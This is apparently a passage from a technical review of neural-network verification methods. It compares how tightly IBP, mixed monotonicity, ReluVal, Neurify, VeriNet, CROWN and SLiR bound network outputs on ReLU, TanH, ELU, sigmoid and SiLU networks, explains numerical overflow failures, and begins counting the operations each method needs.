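SLiR replaces hand-written rules with a single procedure. It first fixes a slope m, then shifts a line with that slope until it just clears the curve. For an upper line mz + b on the interval [l, u], the required intercept b is

the largest value of φ(z) − mz for z between l and u.

For a lower line, it is the smallest value. The result is sound for every slope m, including negative ones, so gradient steps can tune m without checking soundness again.

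For sigmoid, TanH and ELU, the extreme value must lie at an end of the interval or at a point where the curve's slope equals m, and a formula gives those points. For ELU, the only candidates besides the ends are 0 and ln m. On [−10, 10] with m = 0.55, SLiR would test ln 0.55 = −0.60 and find −0.12, the intercept of the parallel tangent in the ELU example.

SiLU has no such formula. SLiR encloses the function's graph once between two chains of short line segments, using a known limit on how steep the function can be. It then computes each intercept from the segments, which is fast enough to repeat at every gradient step. It also excludes slopes for which some other line would be tighter. For the upper line of SiLU on [−4, −1], this leaves slopes from about −0.067 to −0.053.

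Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN on 100 images per network, before and after 20 gradient steps for each bound. The table gives the number of images for which each tool proved that small pixel changes could not alter the network's answer. The SLiR results for sigmoid, TanH and ELU use its exact formulas.

| Network | α-CROWN, before | α-CROWN, after | SLiR, before | SLiR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
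| Digits, sigmoid | 27 | 33 | 29 | 33 |
| Digits, TanH | 10 | 20 | 16 | 21 |
| Digits, ELU | not supported | not supported | 62 | 64 |
| Digits, SiLU | 34 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| Photographs, SiLU | 2 | 5 | 23 | 23 |

After tuning, the tools performed almost equally on sigmoid and TanH, but a large gap remained on SiLU, where SLiR already had its full lead before tuning. LinSyn and SOL, two earlier general-purpose methods that compute one fixed pair of lines per neuron, also verified 76 images on the SiLU digit network. The advantage on SiLU therefore seems to come from bounding the function as a whole rather than from tuning the slopes. An attack found counterexamples for 14 of the 100 digit images, so no sound tool could have verified more than 86.

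For the activation functions that SLiR and α-CROWN both cover, SLiR needed 154 lines of code and α-CROWN needed 1,340. With tuning, SLiR was slower on the SiLU digit network, taking 5,860 seconds compared with α-CROWN's 3,959. Without tuning, SLiR took 567 seconds and verified 29 more images than tuned α-CROWN.

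## What did the 2022 side-by-side comparison find on ReLU networks?

On ReLU networks, VeriNet and CROWN gave the tightest bounds in Meyer's comparison, with identical scores, followed by Neurify, ReluVal and IBP. Most of the evidence for this order is indirect. Meyer compared each of the five methods with a sixth, mixed monotonicity, and counted the networks on which mixed monotonicity did at least as well.

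Meyer posted the study as a preprint in November 2021, and *IEEE Control Systems Letters* published a revised version with different tests in 2022. The preprint gives average output widths, which allow a direct ranking of all six methods. The published version omits these widths but counts wins and ties separately, which the preprint does not.

### How mixed monotonicity works

Mixed monotonicity starts from the same fact as ReluVal's monotonicity check. If the output only rises or only falls with each input, running the network at two opposite corners of the input box gives the exact range. Control theorists used this idea to bound the states a dynamical system can reach before Meyer adapted it to neural networks.

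Most networks are less regular, so the method adds a correction. Suppose an input's interval has width w, and the output's slope with respect to that input lies between a negative number p and a positive number q. If the midpoint of [p, q] is zero or more, the method treats the output as rising with that input and widens the output interval by |p|w at each end. Otherwise, it treats the output as falling and widens the interval by qw at each end. With several inputs, the method sums the corrections.

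The correction is sound for a simple reason. If the slope of f is never below p, then g(x) = f(x) + |p|x never decreases, so on an interval from a to b its smallest value is g(a). Since f(x) = g(x) − |p|x, the value of f can't drop below

g(a) − |p|b = f(a) − |p|(b − a).

The same reasoning gives the upper bound.

The method computes its slope bounds with the chain rule, multiplying the weight matrices by an interval for each activation function's slope. ReluVal does the same when it chooses an input to split. The dependency problem also affects these products, so the slope intervals tend to widen with depth.

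To limit this, Meyer applies the corner rule to every "partial network", or run of consecutive layers. A network with L layers contains L(L + 1)/2 of them, so a five-layer network has 15 and a ten-layer network has 55. At each layer, the algorithm intersects the intervals from all the partial networks that end there and uses the result as the input box for those that start at the next layer.

Network B from the section on provable tightness needs these partial networks. Its input x lies in [−1, 2], and its output, ReLU(h₁ + 3) − ReLU(h₁ + 2) with h₁ = ReLU(x), is always 1. For the whole network, the chain rule gives a slope of [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], so the correction is 3 and the interval is [−2, 4], which is wider than IBP's [−1, 3]. For the partial network that starts at h₁, the slope is 1 − 1 = 0, so the interval is [1, 1].

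Mixed monotonicity's 100% score against IBP on ReLU networks follows from its design. A partial network with a single layer always reproduces IBP's rule. If the activation function never decreases, each slope has the sign of its weight, so there is no correction, and the two corners are the end points that IBP would choose. Mixed monotonicity intersects this interval with others, so its bounds always lie within IBP's.

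The comparison with the other methods varies by network. Network A, which outputs x + 1 − ReLU(x) through three hidden neurons, has a slope in [0, 1], so the corner rule gives the exact range. Network E, a new example with the same input interval, outputs ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Its slope interval is [−2, 1], and the corner rule gives [−3, 3] for the whole network. The last layer alone gives the narrower interval [−2, 2], the same as IBP, and this becomes the final answer.

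| Method | Network A | Network B | Network E |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | [−5, 6] | [−1, 3] | [−2, 2] |
| ReluVal | [−2, 3] | [−1, 3] | [−2, 2] |
| Neurify | [0, 5/3] | [1/3, 5/3] | [−2/3, 4/3] |
| VeriNet | [0, 5/3] | exactly 1 | [−2/3, 4/3] |
| Mixed monotonicity | [0, 1] | exactly 1 | [−2, 2] |
| True range | [0, 1] | exactly 1 | [0, 1] |

The correction is equivalent to writing the function as the difference of two functions that never decrease, here g(x) and |p|x. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* proves that the interval from such a difference can't be narrower than the function's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls. Network E's output rises by 1 and falls by 1, so no such difference can give an interval narrower than 2, although the true range has width 1. The corner rule gives an interval of width 6 for the whole network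 because it allows for the worst slope over the entire input interval. The 2026 paper avoids most of this extra width by building each network as a difference of two rising subnetworks and training it to keep the interval small.

### The test networks

Meyer's Matlab versions of the bounding steps follow the original papers, not the tools' later code. The comparison therefore uses two expressions per neuron for Neurify, not the error-based method in its public code. Meyer measures tightness by the 2-norm of the output widths.

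For the preprint, Meyer generated 1,000 random ReLU networks, each with 1 to 10 layers, 1 to 10 inputs and outputs, and 1 to 30 neurons in each hidden layer. The input box extended 0.1 in each direction from a random centre whose coordinates lay between −1 and 1.

The published version has three test sets:

- 10,000 small random networks with 1 to 5 layers
- 1,000 large random networks
- three trained networks for recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each tested on 250 images.

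The trained networks came from the benchmarks of the 2021 verification competition. In the preprint, Meyer had used only random networks, arguing that a handful of trained ones would reveal little about the relative quality of the bounding methods. Adding three trained networks makes the study more realistic, but the 750 digit cases still involve only three sets of weights.

Meyer concludes from the results on digit images and random networks together that the methods complement one another, with each outperforming the others on "a significant percentage of the tested inputs and networks". Meyer's (2024) slides, *Safety verification of AI models and other AI works at ESTAS lab*, summarize the tightness comparison as "Complementarity". That conclusion fits the results on small ReLU networks much better than those on large ones.

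### Wins and ties on the small networks

On the 10,000 small networks, mixed monotonicity was at least as tight as CROWN in 43% of cases and strictly tighter in 12%. The two methods therefore tied in 31% of cases, and CROWN was strictly tighter in the remaining 57%.

When one method did better, it was CROWN more than four times out of five, so the contest was less even than the 43% figure alone suggests. The preprint is easier to misread because its table heading implies a count of networks where mixed monotonicity was "tighter", but according to the text, the count includes equal results. The preprint's 21% against CROWN may therefore include few networks where mixed monotonicity was strictly tighter.

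Many of the ties probably come from networks with only one layer. These have no hidden neurons, so IBP's interval is exact for each output. The other methods are exact too if they apply the final ReLU directly to the last pre-activation bounds instead of enclosing it between lines. Meyer's 2023 paper, which also lets the weights vary, handles the last layer this way. In its one-layer tests, VeriNet's method and mixed monotonicity both produced intervals with an average width of 21.2.

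If the earlier study did the same and drew the five depths with equal probability, about 20% of the small networks had one layer and ended in a tie. These networks would account for about two thirds of all the ties with CROWN. On the deeper networks, CROWN would be tighter in about 71% of cases, tied in 14% and looser in 15%. The preprint drew depths from 1 to 10, so one-layer networks would make up about 10% of its cases. That is nearly half of the 21% on which mixed monotonicity was at least as tight as CROWN.

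Deeper networks can also produce ties. If every output neuron is provably inactive, every method returns zero. If a hidden layer has only one neuron and that neuron is provably inactive, everything after it is constant. A random test set includes some of these cases, but they don't show how well the methods handle unstable neurons.

Mixed monotonicity can still outperform other methods on some networks, as it does on Network A against methods that use parallel lines. It does best when the output rises or falls steadily with each input. A shallow network with a narrow input box is more likely to behave this way, because fewer neurons are unstable and the slope intervals widen over fewer layers.

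### The large networks

The large networks gave a much clearer result. The table comes from the published counts, with ties again obtained by subtraction.

| Compared with | Mixed monotonicity tighter | Tied | Other method tighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ReluVal | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Neurify | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| VeriNet | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| CROWN | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Mixed monotonicity was never strictly tighter than any of the five. It equalled VeriNet and CROWN on one network in 1,000.

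The 100% in the first two rows consists entirely of ties, because IBP, ReluVal and mixed monotonicity gave intervals of equal width throughout, up to rounding. The intervals must also have been the same, since those from ReluVal and mixed monotonicity always lie within IBP's, and an interval inside another can have the same width only if the two are identical.

Network E shows how this can happen. Both hidden neurons are unstable, so ReluVal replaces them with constants and becomes identical to IBP. In a larger network, if every neuron in the first hidden layer is unstable, ReluVal has no expressions left to carry forward and matches IBP in all later layers. The slope intervals also include zero for most inputs, because each unstable neuron contributes an interval from zero to some positive or negative number. The corrections then grow so large that only the single-layer partial networks,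 which reproduce IBP, affect the result. This is the most likely explanation for the ties, although the published counts aren't enough to confirm it.

Neurify, VeriNet and CROWN keep a linear expression for an unstable neuron, and all three gave tighter bounds than the other methods on at least 98% of the large networks. The counts don't show how these three rank against each other, because a method scores the same whether its bounds are slightly tighter than those of mixed monotonicity or tighter by a factor of a thousand.

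Some direct rankings follow from the preprint's percentages. Mixed monotonicity was at least as tight as ReluVal on 60% of the networks, and CROWN was strictly tighter than mixed monotonicity on 79%. Both must hold on at least 39% of the networks (60 + 79 − 100), so CROWN was strictly tighter than ReluVal on at least that share. The same calculation shows that Neurify was tighter than ReluVal on at least 29% of the networks and CROWN was tighter than Neurify on at least 10%. The true shares could be much higher.

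### Average widths

The preprint's average widths for all six methods come from the same 1,000 networks. Meyer divided each network's width by its number of neurons before averaging.

| Method | Average width per neuron | Networks where mixed monotonicity was at least as tight |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 95.8 | 100% |
| Mixed monotonicity | 40.9 | – |
| ReluVal | 31.8 | 60% |
| Neurify | 12.6 | 31% |
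| VeriNet | 0.463 | 21% |
| CROWN | 0.463 | 21% |

The five tools rank in the same order in both columns. ReluVal's average width is a third of IBP's, and Neurify's is about 40% of ReluVal's. But the average for VeriNet and CROWN is 27 times smaller than Neurify's, even though all three tools bound a first-layer neuron with the same two lines.

The jump after Neurify probably reflects the loss on Network B, where errors cancel in VeriNet and CROWN but not in Neurify. In a deep network, the extra width enters the next layer's relaxations and can grow again.

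Mixed monotonicity is at least as tight as CROWN on 21% of the networks, yet its average width is 88 times as large. Both can be true because a few networks with very wide bounds can greatly raise the average while barely changing the percentage. Suppose two methods both have a width of 0.4 on 99 of 100 networks, and widths of 6.7 and 4,050 on the last one. They tie on 99% of the networks, but their averages are 0.463 and 40.9, the same as CROWN's and mixed monotonicity's in the preprint.

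Similarly, mixed monotonicity is at least as tight as ReluVal on 60% of the networks, but its average bound is 29% wider. It must therefore be much looser on some of the other 40%.

Deep networks are the likely source of the extreme widths. In Meyer's 2023 paper, the average width for mixed monotonicity on ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer is 21.2 for one layer, 201 for two, 2,144 for three and about 44 billion for ten. That test varied the weights and biases as well as the inputs, so the widths grow faster than in the preprint, but it shows how the deepest networks dominate an average over depths. If widths grew about tenfold per layer, the ten-layer networks alone would account for roughly nine tenths of the total. Dividing by the number of neurons barely reduces this effect, because that number grows only in proportion to depth.

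The averages also depend on the scale of the weights, and Meyer does not state how the random weights were drawn. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight doubles the width once per layer, which multiplies a one-layer network's width by 2 and a ten-layer network's by 1,024. Every win and tie stays the same, but the average depends even more on the deepest networks. The factors of 27 and 88 are therefore specific to this set of networks. A median width, or separate averages for each depth, would have been more informative.

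In the later study, Meyer interprets the earlier results as showing that VeriNet's method often outperforms mixed monotonicity when only the inputs vary. Mixed monotonicity does better when the weights and biases vary too. On two-layer networks, its average width was 201, compared with 263 for the extended version of VeriNet's method.

### Random and trained weights

Meyer was able to test thousands of network sizes and depths by using random networks, but people verify trained ones. Whether the results apply to trained networks depends partly on how much training tightens or loosens IBP's bounds.

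Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define a network's tightness as the width of the smallest possible output interval divided by the width of IBP's interval. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. For a two-layer network with no activation functions and normally distributed random weights centred on zero, the ratio of the two average widths is

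τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)),

where d is the number of hidden neurons and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The value shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d. With 30 hidden neurons, the widest layer in Meyer's preprint, it is about 0.23, so IBP's interval is more than four times too wide on average.

Depth reduces tightness more than width does. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness of an L-layer network of this kind is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋, where d is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. With ten layers and 30 neurons in each hidden layer, IBP's interval is at least 1,600 times too wide. Rescaling the weights does not change this ratio. In experiments, ReLU networks with random weights also lost tightness gradually with width and exponentially with depth.

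*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) also finds that interval bounds explode in untrained networks and traces the growth to IBP's layer rule. Each layer multiplies the average interval width by the number of incoming neurons times the average absolute weight, and the ReLU then halves it on average. With 30 incoming neurons and normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 1/√30, each layer and its ReLU together multiply the width by about 2.2, so nine layers multiply it by more than 1,000.

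Random weights thus put IBP at a severe disadvantage, and ordinary training does not remove it. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10's small photographs in several ways and measured tightness for very small input boxes. PGD training, which uses harmful inputs found by gradient search, gave a tightness of 0.001 for pixel changes of up to 2/255 and 0.007 for changes of up to 8/255. Training with IBP gave 0.803 and 0.977 for the same two limits.

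A large gap between IBP and methods that preserve dependencies is therefore likely on networks trained without IBP. The gap nearly disappears on networks trained with IBP, as experiments by Lyu and colleagues also showed. Its size is harder to generalize, since IBP's average width is 207 times CROWN's in the preprint, while Zhao and colleagues found a factor of about 21 for hidden neurons on competition problems.

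The order of the other methods is less certain to carry over, because the tightness measure concerns only IBP and the proportion of unstable neurons matters more for the others. Mao and colleagues note that only about 1% of neurons are unstable on the networks and input changes usually studied in certified training. With so few unstable neurons, ReluVal keeps most of its expressions and should come much closer to Neurify and VeriNet than it did on Meyer's large random networks, where it was no better than IBP.

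### Did Meyer's CROWN use the adaptive slope?

In the preprint, VeriNet and CROWN have the same average width to three significant figures and the same 21% score. They also have the same scores on the large networks. Such close agreement is expected if CROWN used parallel lines, because the two methods are then equivalent, but it would be very surprising if CROWN used the adaptive slope.

The adaptive slope narrows the interval for Network A from [0, 5/3] to [0, 1], but widens the one for Network E from [−2/3, 4/3] to [−1, 2]. Over 1,000 random networks, such changes would have to cancel almost exactly to leave the average at 0.463. The two programs also gave different results on TanH networks, where the lines are generally not parallel, so Meyer did not run the same code twice.

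Judging from the scores, Meyer's version of CROWN probably used the parallel slope on ReLU networks. That choice would be partly consistent with the CROWN paper, in which Zhang and colleagues list the parallel slope as an example of a valid lower slope but recommend the adaptive rule.

If the inference is right, the VeriNet and CROWN columns for ReLU networks use the same bounding method, computed forward for VeriNet and backward for CROWN. The study would in effect have tested Fast-Lin, so it would not show how CROWN's adaptive rule performs on these networks. In the CROWN paper, the rule's advantage over Fast-Lin was greater on larger networks, so it might have made little difference on the small random networks in this study.

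## What did the comparison find on sigmoid, TanH, ELU and SiLU networks?

VeriNet and CROWN usually gave tighter bounds than mixed monotonicity on small TanH and ELU networks. On large TanH networks almost all the methods tied, and on large ELU networks plain IBP beat VeriNet in most cases. Meyer got no bounds from VeriNet or CROWN on a sigmoid network, or from CROWN on any large ELU network. In the published tables, these failed runs all count as wins for mixed monotonicity.

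The comparison on these networks leaves out ReluVal and Neurify because they handle only piecewise linear functions. The results for IBP on SiLU, and for VeriNet and CROWN on ELU, partly reflect Meyer's extensions, so the first table marks them "added".

### Small networks

Meyer used random networks of the same sizes as for ReLU, and the large ones have five to ten layers. The table shows the results on the 10,000 small networks, with ties calculated by subtraction.

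| Function | Compared with | Support | Mixed monotonicity tighter | Tied | Other method tighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TanH | IBP | native | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| TanH | VeriNet | native | 11% | 21% | 68% |
| TanH | CROWN | native | 10% | 21% | 69% |
| ELU | IBP | native | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| ELU | VeriNet | added | 19% | 21% | 60% |
| ELU | CROWN | added | 17% | 21% | 62% |
| SiLU | IBP | added | 79% | 21% | 0% |

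The tie rate is 21% in most rows, which supports the earlier guess that many ties come from one-layer networks, since these should make up about 20% of the set. ReLU networks had more ties, 31% in total with CROWN, and the extra ones probably involve inactive neurons. TanH and ELU have no exactly flat stretch that could produce such ties.

If the methods tied on all the one-layer networks, VeriNet was tighter on about 85% of the deeper TanH networks and mixed monotonicity was tighter on about 14%. For ELU, the shares are 75% and 24%. VeriNet's lead is therefore smaller on ELU, where it uses the lines that Meyer added, than on TanH, where it uses its own.

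Mixed monotonicity's lowest score against the four tools other than IBP was 15%, according to the preprint's abstract. Its lowest score on ReLU networks was 21%, so the 15% must come from TanH or ELU networks. A lower score than in the published tests is expected, because fewer of the preprint's networks had a single layer.

### TanH on large networks

On the 1,000 large TanH networks, mixed monotonicity tied with IBP and VeriNet on every network. It tied with CROWN on 98% and gave tighter bounds on the other 2%. Meyer calls the tied bounds "approximately equal" and notes that such ties are most common for functions that nearly saturate, as TanH does.

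TanH levels off at −1 and 1. If the pre-activation bounds of an output neuron are wide enough, any method that applies TanH to them returns almost exactly [−1, 1]. Whether this happened depends on the unknown scale of the random weights, but it happens with two common choices of scale.

Suppose the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, with an average absolute value of 0.5. If each of 750 inputs can vary by ±0.1, the pre-activation interval of a first-layer neuron has a radius of about 0.1 · 750 · 0.5 = 37.5. Its midpoint is usually within 18 of zero, so the interval normally extends past both −19 and 19, where double-precision arithmetic rounds TanH to exactly −1 or 1. All the methods have exact pre-activation bounds in this layer, but the resulting TanH bounds usually span the function's full range and provide almost no useful information for bounding the next layer.

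Training often starts with much smaller weights, whose standard deviation is 1/√n for a neuron with n inputs. With these weights, the first radius is only about 2.2. With 150 neurons per hidden layer, IBP's radius rises to about 9.5 in the second layer, where TanH is within about 0.00000001 of its limits. VeriNet's lines keep the intervals narrower, but a rough calculation still gives a radius of about 7 by the fifth layer. TanH is then within about 0.00001 of its limits, so the output bounds would be practically equal.

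Saturation is therefore a good explanation for the ties. The output widths could confirm it, since a saturated network with 10 to 50 outputs must have a width between 6.3 and 14.1 on Meyer's measure. However, Meyer did not publish the widths for these networks. Saturation does not explain IBP's 2% of wins over CROWN. If CROWN applies the last TanH directly, its interval can't be wider than [−1, 1], so either IBP's bounds had not fully saturated on those networks or CROWN's runs failed.

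The interval [−1, 1] is a trivial bound for TanH, so these ties show that the large networks were too hard for all the methods, not that the methods are equally good.

Trained TanH networks can be much easier to verify. *PRIMA* (2021) introduces a tighter method that relaxes several neurons together, but it also includes tests of DeepPoly, a bounding method similar to CROWN in its principles and precision. On a TanH network for handwritten digits with six layers of 100 neurons, DeepPoly proved 38 of 97 images safe against pixel changes of up to 0.006, and on a nine-layer version it proved 18 of 98. These proofs would have been very unlikely if DeepPoly's bounds on the hidden neurons had filled [−1, 1]. The networks were trained, and the input box was about 17 times narrower than Meyer's in each direction.

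The CROWN paper also reports an average certified radius of 0.0118 for a trained three-layer TanH network on digits, compared with 0.0258 for a ReLU network of the same size. On six-layer networks for small colour photographs, the radii were 0.00055 for TanH and 0.00114 for ReLU. CROWN's guarantees were about half as large on TanH as on ReLU, but still nontrivial.

### ELU on large networks

Mixed monotonicity tied with IBP on all the large ELU networks. Its bounds were tighter than VeriNet's on 79% of these networks, tied on 19% and looser on 2%. IBP was therefore also tighter than VeriNet on 79%, up to rounding.

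On large ReLU networks, VeriNet was tighter than IBP 99.9% of the time. ELU never differs from ReLU by more than 1, so the two are practically the same on a pre-activation interval hundreds of units wide. The reversal must therefore come from how Meyer's version of VeriNet bounds ELU.

That version uses the midpoint tangent as its lower line. The gap between this line and the chord above it can be wide, and VeriNet stores that gap as an error. The table shows the effect on a single neuron with z between −10 and 10. The last row uses the tangent parallel to the chord, which Meyer did not test.

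| Function and lower line | Range of the expression | Stored error | VeriNet's interval | IBP's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, parallel line | [−5, 5] | 5 | [−5, 10] | [0, 10] |
| ELU, midpoint tangent | [−10, 10] | 9 | [−10, 19] | [−1, 10] |
| ELU, parallel tangent | [−5.62, 5.38] | 4.62 | [−5.62, 10] | [−1, 10] |

With the midpoint tangent, VeriNet's interval is 29 wide and IBP's is 11. The upper end of VeriNet's interval is too high because VeriNet adds the largest gap between the two lines everywhere, even at z = 10, where they meet.

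VeriNet's interval for a single neuron is wider than IBP's in every row, including ReLU. Its advantage on ReLU appears in later layers, where each neuron adds up many expressions in the same inputs and these partly cancel. New errors from different neurons do not cancel, so they matter most in a wide, deep network. For ReLU, the stored error is 5, half the width of IBP's interval. For ELU with the midpoint tangent, it is 9, more than four fifths of IBP's width, and the range of the expression adds to that, so much of the benefit of keeping expressions is lost.

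The parallel tangent has a stored error of 4.62, slightly smaller than ReLU's. If VeriNet used this tangent, it would probably regain on ELU networks most of the lead it has on large ReLU networks. The 79% therefore reflects one choice of lower line and is a poor guide to how well VeriNet's approach could handle ELU.

The same weakness affects the small networks less because their pre-activation intervals are narrower, so the midpoint tangent stays close to the curve at both ends. VeriNet was still ahead on 60% of the small ELU networks.

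### SiLU

Meyer ran only IBP and mixed monotonicity on the SiLU networks, so these results cannot be used to rank ReluVal, Neurify, VeriNet or CROWN. Mixed monotonicity gave tighter bounds than IBP on 79% of the small networks and tied on the other 21%, which suggests it was tighter on nearly every small network with more than one layer. The two methods tied on every large network.

IBP never did best, which is surprising for SiLU because it is not monotonic. For example, suppose the input z to one SiLU neuron lies between −4 and 0. The slope of SiLU on this interval ranges from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the corner rule treats the output as increasing. It takes the outputs at the endpoints, −0.07 and 0, and widens the interval by 0.1 · 4 = 0.4 at each end, which gives [−0.47, 0.40]. Meyer's extended version of IBP gives the exact range, [−0.28, 0].

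The algorithm printed in the preprint would therefore do worse than IBP on some SiLU networks. The published tests must have included another step, most likely intersecting each layer's bounds with the exact range of the activation function. On a large network, the corrections grow so much that this exact range alone would determine the bounds, giving the same result as IBP.

### How a horizontal line breaks the arithmetic

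Meyer also tested one trained sigmoid network, a handwritten-digit classifier from the 2021 verification competition. It has 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 200 neurons. Meyer used 250 images and let each pixel change by up to 0.012. VeriNet and CROWN failed on all 250, so only IBP and mixed monotonicity returned any bounds, and IBP's were always looser. The published table still gives mixed monotonicity a score of 100% against VeriNet and CROWN.

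According to Meyer, the bounds of VeriNet and CROWN were so loose that some pre-activations became extremely negative. The sigmoid is almost horizontal there, and Matlab could not compute its slope from the formula

e⁻ˣ / (1 + e⁻ˣ)².

Double-precision arithmetic can store numbers up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. At x = −800 the calculation goes wrong as follows:

1. The value of e⁸⁰⁰ is too large to store, so Matlab replaces it with infinity.
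2. The denominator, (1 + ∞)², is also infinity.
3. Infinity divided by infinity has no defined value, so the result is NaN, the code for "not a number".

The sigmoid's true slope at x = −800 is less than 10⁻³⁴⁷, so 0 would be a good answer. The equivalent formula σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) gives 0, because Matlab computes σ(−800) as 1/(1 + ∞) = 0 and the slope is then 0 · 1 = 0.

The original formula produces NaN only when x is below about −710, but one such neuron is enough to ruin a run, because any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN. Each neuron in the next layer adds up the outputs of all the neurons in the current one, so a single NaN spreads to the whole next layer.

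CROWN also has a problem with horizontal lines because it writes them in the form a(z + b), as noted for ELU. The program computes b by dividing the line's height by its slope, which is 0. This gives infinity, and multiplying infinity by 0 gives NaN.

The large ELU networks probably trigger this through the midpoint tangent. If a neuron's pre-activation lies between −3,000 and 1,000, the midpoint is −1,000 and the slope of ELU there is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer stores as 0. The tangent should be a horizontal line at −1, but CROWN's form turns it into NaN. Henriksen and Lomuscio write VeriNet's lines as az + b, so the same tangent has a = 0 and b = −1. This would explain why VeriNet returned bounds on the large ELU networks while CROWN failed on every one.

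Meyer blames CROWN's failures on ELU on both loose bounds and the form of the lines. That is reasonable, since a midpoint gets as low as −1,000 only when the interval is very wide. However, storing the intercept directly, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, would give the correct value of −1 for the ELU tangent above. CROWN would then have returned bounds on the large ELU networks, but it is unclear from the study whether they would have been tighter than IBP's.

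On sigmoid networks, CROWN needs both repairs. Replacing only the slope formula would introduce a division by zero for large positive pre-activations. Above about 37, a computer rounds σ(x) to exactly 1, so σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) becomes exactly 0, and CROWN's form divides by it. The original formula still gives a tiny positive slope there.

### Can loose bounds explain the sigmoid failures?

Overflow explains how a very negative pre-activation stops a run, but not why VeriNet and CROWN would compute such a negative bound on this network. Meyer repeated the test with pixel changes of up to 0.000012, a thousandth of the original limit, and saw the same failure.

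The network's true pre-activations are very unlikely to come near −710. Each hidden sigmoid neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1, so a sum over 200 of them can reach −710 only if the weights average about 3.5 in size, leaving the bias aside, which would be extraordinary for a network of this kind. IBP's bounds on these outputs also stay between 0 and 1, so its pre-activation bounds could not reach −710 either.

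Bounds based on straight lines can exceed those limits and keep growing. Suppose the weights average 0.1 in size and nothing cancels. With pixel changes of up to 0.012, the first layer's pre-activation intervals are 2 · 784 · 0.1 · 0.012 ≈ 1.9 wide. Each later layer multiplies the width by up to 200 · 0.1 / 4 = 5, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. After five more layers the width is about 5,900, which would be enough for overflow. This estimate is pessimistic, because many terms can cancel when expressions are kept, but it makes runaway bounds at least conceivable for the original input box.

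For the smaller box, the same pessimistic estimate gives a width of only 5.9. The lines are also nearly exact on the narrow intervals this box produces. Where the sigmoid bends in only one direction, the gap between the chord and the parallel tangent is at most about 0.012 times the square of the interval's width. In the first layer, this limit is about 0.00000004. Correct versions of VeriNet and CROWN would therefore behave almost like exact linear calculations, and loose relaxations could not produce a bound of −710.

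Depth alone can't be the reason either. Meyer's versions of VeriNet and CROWN returned bounds on a ReLU digit network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, for pixel changes of up to 0.03. Those bounds were tighter than mixed monotonicity's on 84% of the images.

### The original tools on the same benchmark

The sigmoid network belongs to the "eran" set in the 2021 competition. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* by Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) describes the set as 36 images for a ReLU network with eight hidden layers and 36 for the sigmoid network. Both networks had ordinary training, with no special steps to make them easier to verify. For each image, a tool had five minutes to prove that small pixel changes could not alter the network's answer, or to find a change that did.

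The report gives one total for both networks. Only 36 of the problems involve ReLU, so any tool that solved more than 36 must have solved some sigmoid problems.

| Tool | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Sigmoid problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 60 | 1 | at least 25 of 36 |
| VeriNet | 48 | 1 | at least 13 of 36 |
| ERAN | 46 | 1 | at least 11 of 36 |

These figures are minimums that assume each tool solved every ReLU problem. That seems unlikely, because OVAL, a strong verifier that did not support sigmoid, solved only 21 problems in the set. If VeriNet did about as well as OVAL on the ReLU network, it solved about 28 of the 36 sigmoid problems.

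The competition used the same pixel limit for the sigmoid network as Meyer did, 0.012. VeriNet therefore produced useful bounds on a network where Meyer's version of it returned NaN even when the input box was much smaller. VeriNet and α,β-CROWN competed as full verifiers with refinement, so their totals do not measure the bounding step alone. But both tools depend on that step and could not have proved anything if it had returned NaN.

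Tests of DeepPoly come closer to testing the bounding step. *PRIMA* includes results for a sigmoid digit-classification network with six layers of 200 neurons, probably the competition's network or a similar one, under pixel changes of up to 0.012. DeepPoly proved 43 of 99 images safe without splitting anything, taking about one second per image. The paper's own, tighter method proved 73 but took an average of 267 seconds. DeepPoly's bounds were good enough to separate ten classes on 43 images, so they can't have been close to overflow.

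CROWN's own code also works on sigmoid networks. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified radius of 0.0212 on a three-layer sigmoid network with 1,024 neurons per layer, almost twice the change that Meyer allowed. But the network is shallower than the competition's, and the radius covers only one randomly chosen wrong class per image rather than all nine.

The 250 failures therefore most likely come from Meyer's Matlab versions or from the way the program loaded the network and images. For example, if the network expects pixel values between 0 and 1 but the program supplied values between 0 and 255, pre-activations could be hundreds of times too large, whatever the size of the input box. The published description is not detailed enough to identify the fault. A simple check would be to run the two bounding steps on a single image with no pixel change, because the bounds should then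 equal the network's ordinary output.

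## What do the measured runtimes show?

IBP needs the least computation of the five methods. Its computation grows in proportion to a network's depth, while CROWN's grows with the square of the depth, and a 2026 test found both growth rates in practice. Only Meyer has timed all five methods, and those timings are harder to interpret because ReluVal and Neurify were thousands of times slower than VeriNet on a digit network, although the three methods need similar numbers of multiplications.

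### Operation counts

Suppose a network has n₀ inputs and L layers of n neurons each. Matrix products make up most of the computation in every method, so counting their multiplications gives a fair estimate of the total.

IBP multiplies each layer's weight matrix by two vectors, the midpoints and the radii. Each product takes n² multiplications, or n·n₀ in the first layer.

ReluVal and Neurify multiply the weight matrix by a table of coefficients, because each neuron's expression has one coefficient per input. Each product takes about n²n₀ multiplications. The sign rule requires four products per layer, since it combines positive and negative weights with lower and upper expressions. The first layer requires none, because its coefficients are the weights.

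VeriNet computes only one of these products per layer, but it also updates its error matrix. Each layer adds up to n columns to that matrix, one per unstable neuron, so at layer i the matrix has up to (i − 1)n columns and the update takes up to (i − 1)n³ multiplications.

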